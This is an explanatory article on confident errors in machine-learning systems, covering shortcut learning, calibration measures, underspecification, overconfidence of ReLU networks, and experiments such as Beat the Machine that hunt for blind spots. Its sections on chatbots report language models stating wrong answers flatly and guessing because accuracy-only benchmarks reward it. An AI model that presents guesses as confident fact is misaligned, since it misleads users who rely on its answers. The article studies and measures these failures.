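# Unintended machine behaviours found by studying confident errors in deployed systems

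## What a confident error is and what accuracy measures

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. That rule can differ from the one its makers wanted and still give right answers most of the time. Researchers have found such unintended behaviours by studying confident errors, which are wrong answers that a system gives with high confidence.

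*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Whiskers and nose shape would also help, but colour separates the animals perfectly in these photographs, so the classifier may use colour alone. If it does, it labels a picture of a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

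The photographs the classifier learns from are its training data. Developers usually set aside a random portion of their examples as a test set, to check the finished model on cases it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model gets right. A test set from this collection would contain no white dogs either, so the classifier could score 100%. Colour here is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but is not what the developers meant the model to use. Relying on it causes errors when there is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases in use differ from those in the training and test data. White dogs form a subgroup, a set of cases that share a feature, and a model may do much worse on a subgroup than it does on average. If white dogs made up 2% of the animals in use, and the classifier got all of them wrong and all the others right, its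 accuracy in use would still be 98%.

Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see their faces. The survey distinguishes shortcuts that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds appear mostly against water, so even a representative sample would let a model identify them by the background. A dataset with no white dogs is an example of the second kind, because white dogs exist and only unrepresentative sampling would leave them out.

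### Counting errors

Accuracy treats all errors alike, which can be misleading when one kind is rare and costly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, consider a filter that looks for hate speech on web pages, so that companies can keep their advertisements away from it. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. Suppose that the filter judges 95% of each kind of page correctly. For 20,000 pages, 20 of them hateful, the counts are:

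| | Filter flags the page | Filter passes the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful page | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless page | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

- A false positive is a harmless page that the filter flags (999 here).
- A false negative is a hateful page that the filter passes (1 here).
- Sensitivity is the share of hateful pages that the filter catches, 19 out of 20 or 95%.
- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random hateful page gets a higher score from the filter than a random harmless one. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

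The filter's accuracy is 19,000 out of 20,000, also 95%. A filter that passed every page would have 99.9% accuracy but zero sensitivity. The advertiser cares most about the one hateful page that the filter let through, and an inspector who drew pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find it.

### Confidence and calibration

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between those scores and the results. By the definition in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 should be right. To measure the mismatch, they sort a model's answers into bands by confidence and take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

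ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in band b, and n is the number of answers overall.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, a 110-layer image network was more accurate than an older five-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so this pattern no longer holds for neural networks in general. Guo and colleagues also proposed a simple fix called temperature scaling, which corrects all of a model's scores with a single number that developers choose using held-out cases.

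Good calibration does not get rid of confident errors. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on about five of every hundred answers it gives with 0.95 confidence. Those five may be unrelated or may all involve white dogs, and the calibration figure would be the same. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for errors, so that those it found would be systematic mistakes rather than products of badly scaled scores. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out cases used to fit it resemble those the model will later receive, which is not true under distribution shift.

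### Errors that nobody checks

Researchers call a confident error an "unknown unknown" because nothing in the model's output marks it as doubtful. A "known unknown" is a case to which the model assigns low confidence.

The distinction matters because organisations use confidence scores to decide what people should check. Guo and colleagues suggest that an automated diagnosis system should pass a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Developers often use low confidence to choose examples for people to label, a practice called active learning. This finds errors efficiently because low-confidence predictions tend to be wrong more often. But a white dog that the classifier labels "cat" with 0.97 confidence never reaches a human checker. Attenberg and colleagues object that these methods search only low-confidence cases and so cannot find confident errors.

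A confident error may go unnoticed. If a fraud detector misses a stolen card, the bank learns of it when the cardholder eventually complains, but usually nobody reports a hateful page that a filter has passed. Random checks include confident answers, but reviewers have to read thousands of pages for each miss they find.

Attenberg and colleagues borrowed the phrase "unknown unknowns" from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, to describe confident errors, and built a game that paid people to find them. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) credits them with this use of the term and calls a region where such errors gather a "blind spot". *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) instead uses "unknown unknowns" to mean aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out. Such a gap in the model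 can cause a confident error but is distinct from the error itself.

In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) announced a Google contest to find confident errors in image recognition. They wrote that earlier searches had helped to uncover "a multitude of unintended machine behaviours". Their post cites two earlier works for this claim but describes none of the behaviours, so the evidence has to come from the individual cases.

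### From an error to a behaviour

If a classifier labels one white dog as a cat, the cause may be a blurred photograph or an odd pose. If it keeps mislabelling white dogs but gets black dogs right, colour is the likely explanation. Testing a black cat would check this, because the classifier should label it as a dog. Right answers often don't reveal which rule a system follows, because many different rules give the same right answers, but a pattern of errors can.

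*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would therefore work equally well on those pictures and on a test set of the same kind. The network did well on such a test set, but it did no better than random guessing once the researchers changed where the shapes appeared, which showed that it had been relying on position.

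Confident errors tend to cluster, which makes it feasible to find a pattern in them. Lakkaraju and colleagues base their search method on the assumption that errors caused by gaps in the training data fall in particular regions and not at random, and the errors that Attenberg and colleagues collected are consistent with this. The variety of the errors found matters as well as their number. Bansal and Weld criticise the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues for valuing a near-copy of a known error as highly as a new kind. On one set of photographs, a search of that type kept returning tabby cats near a cage. Five such pictures establish that a blind spot exists, but a more varied set of five would give a better idea of how far it extends.

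Errors can also distinguish two systems that have the same accuracy. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of zero means that errors coincide no more often than by chance. The researchers compared image-recognition networks with human volunteers on the same pictures. The networks' errors coincided strongly with one another, but only slightly more than chance with people's. The networks therefore probably used different methods from people to recognise objects. A high κ would not have proved that the methods were the same, since different methods can produce the same mistakes.

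Published cases vary in how much they reveal about behaviour. Four questions make them comparable:

- How did someone find the failure?
- What accuracy had developers or testers measured beforehand?
- How confident was the system in its wrong answers?
- What behaviour did the analysis reveal?

It also matters whether the system was in real use, because some of the best-known examples come from research models that nobody deployed. Confidence is hardest to judge for chatbots, which may not show users a confidence score.

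### Reading confidence in a chatbot

The simplest sign of confidence from a chatbot's language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the next words, is a flat assertion, an answer without any hedge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain by itself, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". A flat assertion is therefore weak evidence that the model would give a high number if asked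 how confident it was.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each to state the probability that its answer was right. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Picking one of four options at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The study stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but the difference is small. Its Brier score and that of the model with the best score, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103.

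A stated probability can be far too high and still carry information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 problems that passed the researchers' checks, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The AUC was 0.71, meaning that a problem it solved had usually received a higher forecast than one it did not. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they are not quite the same as confidence in a finished answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a different task, attributing texts to authors by age, and found that stated confidence gave no useful signal of correctness in five of six leading models. How informative a stated probability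 is seems to depend on the model and the task.

The remaining source is the probability that the model computes for each word as it writes. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models often state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, and a measure based on word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that many companies do not release these probabilities for their commercial models, so outsiders often cannot use the measure.

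Word probabilities and similar measures do not expose every false answer either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can produce false statements with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how strongly a model holds to each false answer. It classes answers above a threshold as "delusions" and those below it as ordinary hallucinations, the usual term for falsehoods that a language model makes up. The delusions, which correspond to confident errors, were harder to eliminate and persisted even when the model received evidence against them.

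## Why a high accuracy score leaves room for systematic errors

Accuracy is an average over a limited number of test cases, which usually come from the same source as the training data. A model can therefore score well and still be wrong every time on one kind of case. The reasons are partly arithmetic and partly to do with how developers train and grade models.

### Small subgroups in a large average

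A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on separate subgroups, weighted by their size:

accuracy = Σ (share of cases in subgroup g) × (accuracy on subgroup g)

Suppose a model gives every answer with 0.99 confidence. It gets 99% of ordinary cases right but is wrong on every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the total. Its accuracy is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.9702, or about 97%, which is only about two percentage points lower than if it did as well on the subgroup as on ordinary cases.

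In 10,000 cases, this model makes 298 errors, 98 on ordinary cases and 200 in the subgroup. The subgroup makes up 2% of the cases but accounts for about two thirds of the errors, and anyone who read through the errors would probably notice what most of them had in common. The accuracy score doesn't show this pattern, because it would be the same if the 298 errors had nothing in common.

The problem may not show up in calibration figures either. The model's average confidence is 0.99 and its accuracy is 0.97, so its expected calibration error is only about 0.02. A developer could remove that gap by lowering every score to 0.97. The model would then look almost perfectly calibrated, but it would still give wrong answers with 0.97 confidence on all 200 subgroup cases.

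Calculating accuracy separately for each subgroup can expose systematic errors, but only if developers know which features to divide the cases by. In the invented example of cats and dogs, developers would have no reason to calculate accuracy for white dogs unless they suspected that colour mattered.

### Rare cases

Some cases are so rare that a random check almost never includes them. In the hate-speech example of Attenberg and colleagues, where one page in a thousand is hateful and the filter is 95% accurate, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and meets about 1,000 false alarms on the way. (Their paper prints "95% error rate", a slip for 95% accuracy.)

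The figure of 20,000 pages is an average. A reviewer who reads that many has a 63% chance of finding at least one miss, and would have to read about 60,000 to raise the chance to 95%. Skipping the pages that the filter flagged would save little work, because the filter passes about 95% of all pages. Attenberg and colleagues add that reliable labels often require more than one reader per page. Yet a filter of this quality would pass 50,000 hateful pages in every billion.

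Some kinds of hate speech are much rarer than others, and Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves as a real case. Suppose one such kind makes up 1% of hateful pages and the filter misses all of it. Its sensitivity would fall by about one percentage point and its accuracy by about a thousandth of a point. A random sample of 100,000 pages would contain only about one page of this kind.

### What an error-free test proves

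Even a perfect test result leaves room for errors. Suppose that a model makes no mistakes in n independent tests. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest error rate still compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

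| Tests without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% (one in 20,000) |

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

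According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, which contain far fewer cases. If a subgroup makes up 2% of cases, a test set of 1,000 contains about 20 of its members. Even if the model gets all 20 right, its error rate on the subgroup could be as high as 14% (calculated with the exact equation instead of the approximation because there are so few cases). If a subgroup makes up only 0.1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that a test set of 1,000 contains none of its members.

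The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. A model could answer correctly on a million photographs without a white dog and still be wrong on every photograph with one.

### Different rules with equal scores

A larger test set from the same source might not reveal which rule a model has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the developers get.

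The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In the early stages, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β or D. A growth rate of 0.3 per day, for instance, fits both a disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. In the standard epidemic model, the share of people infected at the same time would peak at about 3% in the first case and about 40% in the second. Their paper shows two forecasts that fit the same early data but have peaks orders of magnitude apart.

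The researchers then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on identical photographs with identical settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test set, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test gave little indication of its score on the altered pictures, so developers could not have found the copy that handled them best by picking the one with the highest standard score.

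Pixelation at this strength is an extreme test. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the spread in accuracy was only about twice that on ordinary photographs. But two copies still disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures on average, compared with 16% of the standard test pictures. A larger model that scored 86.2% on the standard test also varied much more on some altered pictures, so higher accuracy did not remove the problem.

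D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences that mentioned a profession and contained enough clues to settle the answer without relying on gender. They measured how far each model's answers shifted between male and female pronouns. The correlation between these shifts and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Models with almost the same accuracy therefore differed considerably in how much they used occupational stereotypes as a shortcut.

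Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can differ between versions of a model in the same way. The team trained ten versions of a model designed for clinics to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on four familiar types of camera, so a check on those cameras would not have distinguished them, but their calibration clearly differed on a type absent from training.

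D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the test score. For example, water in the background may help to identify a waterbird that is hard to see, and a model that ignored the background would then lose accuracy. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that used the intended features could score just as well as one that used a shortcut, so the test score gives no reason to choose it.

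Models often learn the shortcut during training for several reasons. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a model usually receives only examples and labels, with no instruction about how to solve the task. Training tends to favour a shortcut that is simpler to learn or less noisy than the intended features. Very large models can also memorise the few training examples in which the shortcut fails, and so reach high training accuracy without learning the intended features.

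### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect a model to report low confidence when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network does the opposite for inputs that are far enough away. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. It computes a score f for each class and usually turns the scores into confidences with a formula called the softmax:

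confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r)

The sum runs over all classes r. The result depends only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 10 gives more than 0.9999.

The proof has three steps:

1. The units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input.
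2. Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A path straight outwards therefore cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one for good.
3. From then on, the gap between the scores of classes k and l is α(v_k − v_l)·x plus a constant, where v_k and v_l are the weights for the two classes in that region. The gap between the leading class and every other class grows without limit as α increases, so the confidence approaches 1.

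The exceptions are directions in which the leading classes tie exactly and regions in which two classes have identical weights. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights very unlikely in a normally trained network. The proof holds whether or not x resembles any class, so the network becomes almost certain about inputs that may be meaningless.

Neither temperature scaling nor a rule that rejects low-confidence answers solves this. Temperature scaling divides a growing gap by a fixed number, which only delays the result. A radial basis function network, by contrast, scores an input by its distance from the training examples. Far from them, all its scores shrink towards zero, so its confidence spreads evenly over the classes.

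The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and a picture can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Its error rate on the test set was 8.87%. Its average confidence was 0.95 on the test photographs, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on blurred random noise. None of the ten categories fitted the house numbers or the noise, and splitting its confidence evenly would have given each category 0.10.

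The researchers then trained another version that also received noise images, aiming to spread its confidence evenly across the categories for those images. Its error rate was again 8.87%, but its average confidence on noise was 0.10. The error rates therefore did not show which version was confident about noise. The added training worked less well on inputs that resembled the training data. Average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other categories.

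### Scores that reward guessing

The argument of Kalai and colleagues that most tests reward guessing rests on a short calculation. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and only right answers earn a point, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Saying "I don't know" scores zero on accuracy, so a guess has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance.

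A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if p is above | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software.

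The follow-up article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

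Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on the same questions. A model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that the share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors.

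Stating the scoring rule in the question did not eliminate overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the experiment had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. The experiment shows that grading by accuracy penalises caution, but it does not directly show that such grading made the models overconfident, because the researchers did not train any models under a different grading scheme.

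Like grading, training a model to predict text can lead to false answers. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues considered models with only this training and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They proved that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The bound uses facts seen only once because their number indicates how many others the data leave out. A model of this kind that never gave false answers would therefore have to be poorly calibrated.

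Researchers disagree about whether this makes false answers unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups seem to define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, which appears to include "I don't know".

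### When a model may decline to answer

Some classifiers can refuse difficult cases, an approach researchers now call selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970, which weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for refusing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that a system answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. A system usually answers when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and can reduce the risk.

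Letting a model decline cases when its confidence is low reduces its error rate only if errors tend to have low confidence. A model might get 300 of 10,000 cases wrong, including all 200 cases in a subgroup where its confidence is high. If it declines half of the 9,800 ordinary cases and gets the rest right, it still answers the whole subgroup, so 200 of its 5,100 answers are wrong. Its error rate rises from 3.0% to 3.9%, even though it no longer makes any errors on the ordinary cases.

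*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method intended to guarantee a maximum error rate. The method uses a set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, it measures the error rate among the answers the system would give and calculates an upper limit for the true rate. It then chooses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this limit within a target. The reasoning resembles the rule of three, by which 300 answers without an error would support a limit of about 1%.

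A guarantee that limits errors to 5% of accepted answers applies to the average, so it could still hold if the model always failed on a subgroup making up 2% of those answers. Separate guarantees for each group would address this, but only for groups that someone has already identified. The guarantees also depend on new questions resembling those used to set the threshold for accepting answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly states a condition of this kind, which distribution shift can violate.

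Developers can also train a model to decide for itself when to decline a question. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of this training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to decline. A higher score after this training is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at recognising its own errors.

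### How many confident errors to expect

Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, so a confident error does not always reveal a blind spot. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, make this objection to earlier searches for unknown unknowns, which counted every error above an arbitrary confidence threshold, typically 0.65 for problems with two classes. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of the answers it gives with 0.65 confidence, so finding such errors may only confirm that its confidence scores are accurate.

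Maurer and Bennette compare the number of errors with the number that the scores predict. They call the result the standardized discovery ratio:

ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The expected number of errors is a sum over every case checked, whether the answer was right or wrong. For 100 answers at 0.90, the expected number is ten. The ratio of actual to expected errors is then 1 if ten errors are found and 3 if 30 are found. Small differences can be due to chance. With ten expected errors the standard deviation is three, so 13 errors would be unremarkable but 30 would not. At very high confidence, even a few errors are unlikely to be due to chance. If a calibrated model gave 20 independent answers at 0.99, it would make three or more errors in only about one in a thousand such sets.

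The ratio of actual to predicted errors also depends on which cases are counted. The model with the 2% subgroup made 298 errors in 10,000 answers at 0.99 confidence, where its scores implied 100, so its overall ratio was about 3. In the subgroup, it made 200 errors where its scores implied two, a ratio of 100. Lowering every score to 0.97 would reduce the overall ratio to about 1, but the subgroup's ratio would still be about 33. Maurer and Bennette are right that a raw count of confident errors proves little, but an overall ratio of 1 does not rule out systematic errors in a subgroup.

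Anyone who chooses a group after seeing that errors cluster in it will get a high ratio for that group, even if the errors fell there by chance. A fair test needs new cases of the same kind, including ones the model may get right.

For chatbots, the expected error rate is often uncertain. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. When a chatbot states an answer without a confidence score, there is no predicted number of errors to compare with the actual number. Evidence of a blind spot then has to come from the model failing repeatedly on one kind of question while doing well on similar ones.

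## Experiments that search for confident errors

Random checks seldom find confident errors, so researchers have searched for them directly. Some paid people to think of cases that a model would get wrong. Others wrote programs to select which of a model's answers a person should check. Most of these experiments used research models, and in several the researchers had planted the flaw themselves.

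### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues recruited players for their game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players submitted the addresses of web pages they expected a classifier to misjudge. They received one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Other workers, whom the researchers trusted, judged what each page contained. The researchers used the game to test two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

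The game went through four designs:

1. Players at first had to wait for the judges, which took from a few minutes to a few hours. They could not tell whether they were playing well.
2. The researchers then showed players the classifier's verdict immediately. Players responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these are far easier to find than hateful pages that it has passed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.
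3. The researchers next split the game into two tasks, one for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly recognised as hateful.
4. The final design tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier judged correctly but with little confidence.

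The final payment rule gave players a reason to look for confident errors because it paid more for them than for errors on borderline pages. A flat bonus would have paid the same for both.

For comparison, the researchers had people inspect a stratified sample. They divided the classifier's scores into bands of equal width and drew the same number of pages from each. This usually finds more errors than a plain random sample, because it includes many pages on which the classifier has low confidence.

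| | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

About a quarter of the errors players found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. If that share was the same for both classifiers, about one in 15 hate-speech submissions was an error of this kind (0.25 × 0.27). Most errors in the stratified samples had scores close to the boundary between the two classes.

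The percentages probably overstate how much work the game saves, because players searched the web and saw the classifier's verdict before they submitted anything, and the pages they discarded do not count towards the 27%. The difference in severity is more convincing, because the stratified sample drew as many pages from the high-confidence bands as from the others yet turned up few errors there.

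To see whether the errors were isolated oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the pages that players had found. It learned to tell the offensive pages that the classifier had passed from the harmless ones that it had flagged. The new model did this well on pages held back from its training, which would be difficult if the errors had nothing in common. A model trained on pages from the stratified sample did less well, and neither model performed well on the other's pages. They concluded that the players had found whole areas that the classifier missed.

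Some of this consistency may come from the players, since anyone who finds a type of page that earns 50 cents has a good reason to submit more like it. The researchers do not name the types of page, so the experiment is evidence of blind spots but does not identify the rules behind them. They write that models of this sort score very well on accuracy and AUC, but give no figures for either. They also write that the models in the experiment were not necessarily in commercial use.

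By 2015, when the team published a longer version in a journal, several companies had deployed the game on an industrial scale. The journal article describes the main effect as a change in how firms evaluate their models. The ratio of the top payment to the minimum also seems to have risen, from 250 in the first experiments to 1,000. According to *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?* (Provost, 2017), players earned $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent for a page that it already handled correctly. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a similar project on misconduct in financial institutions. Because the system's data covered only past cases, financial analysts were asked to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught.

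### Choosing which answers to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a simpler job, which is to supply the right answers for cases that a program chooses from an existing collection. The method uses the model's answers and confidence scores but needs no access to its training data or inner workings. The user picks a critical class, one for which false positives are harmful. The search covers every case that the model assigned to this class with a confidence above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.65.

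The program first sorts these cases into groups. It considers many short descriptions, such as "contains this word but not that one", and gives each description q a weight:

g(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

- g₁ measures how much the features of the cases within the group differ, and g₃ does the same for their confidence scores.
- g₂ and g₄ measure how far the group is from other groups, in features and in confidence.
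- g₅ is the length of the description.
- The λs set how much each term matters.

The program repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining cases per unit of weight, until every case belongs to a group. The reason for grouping is that a model probably treats similar cases in the same way when its confidence in them is also similar, so if one is an error, its neighbours may be too.

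The program then has to decide which groups to check. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each group is a slot machine. The program draws a random case from a group, a person gives the right answer, and the program records the utility of the check:

u = (1 if the model was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

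The researchers set γ to 0.2. Checking a photograph had a cost of 1, so finding an error was worth 0.8 and checking a correct answer was worth −0.2. For texts, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest.

The program first checks one case in every group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest sum of average utility so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for groups with few checks, which keeps the program from abandoning a group after one unlucky draw. Groups run out of errors as the search proceeds, so older results count for less. The weight of an old result is the number of unchecked cases left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. If 60 cases were left then and 30 are left now, the result has a weight of one half.

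Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

| Data | How training differed from testing | Critical class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Some subgroups of negative sentences removed | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences about films | Some subgroups removed | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Trained on electronics, tested on books | Positive |
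| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Only black dogs and cats that were not black | Cat |

The program could check 20% of the cases in each search. The researchers measured its regret, which is the utility it lost compared with a policy that always chose the group with the highest expected utility. Their bandit program had the lowest regret on three datasets, but an existing bandit program did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, the complete method also did better than checking cases at random, checking the least confident answers, or checking the pictures least like the training data.

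Errors were concentrated in some groups, as the method requires. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is high when errors are spread evenly over the groups and low when a few groups contain most of them. Entropy was 32–37% lower in the original groups than after the researchers shuffled the cases among groups of the same sizes.

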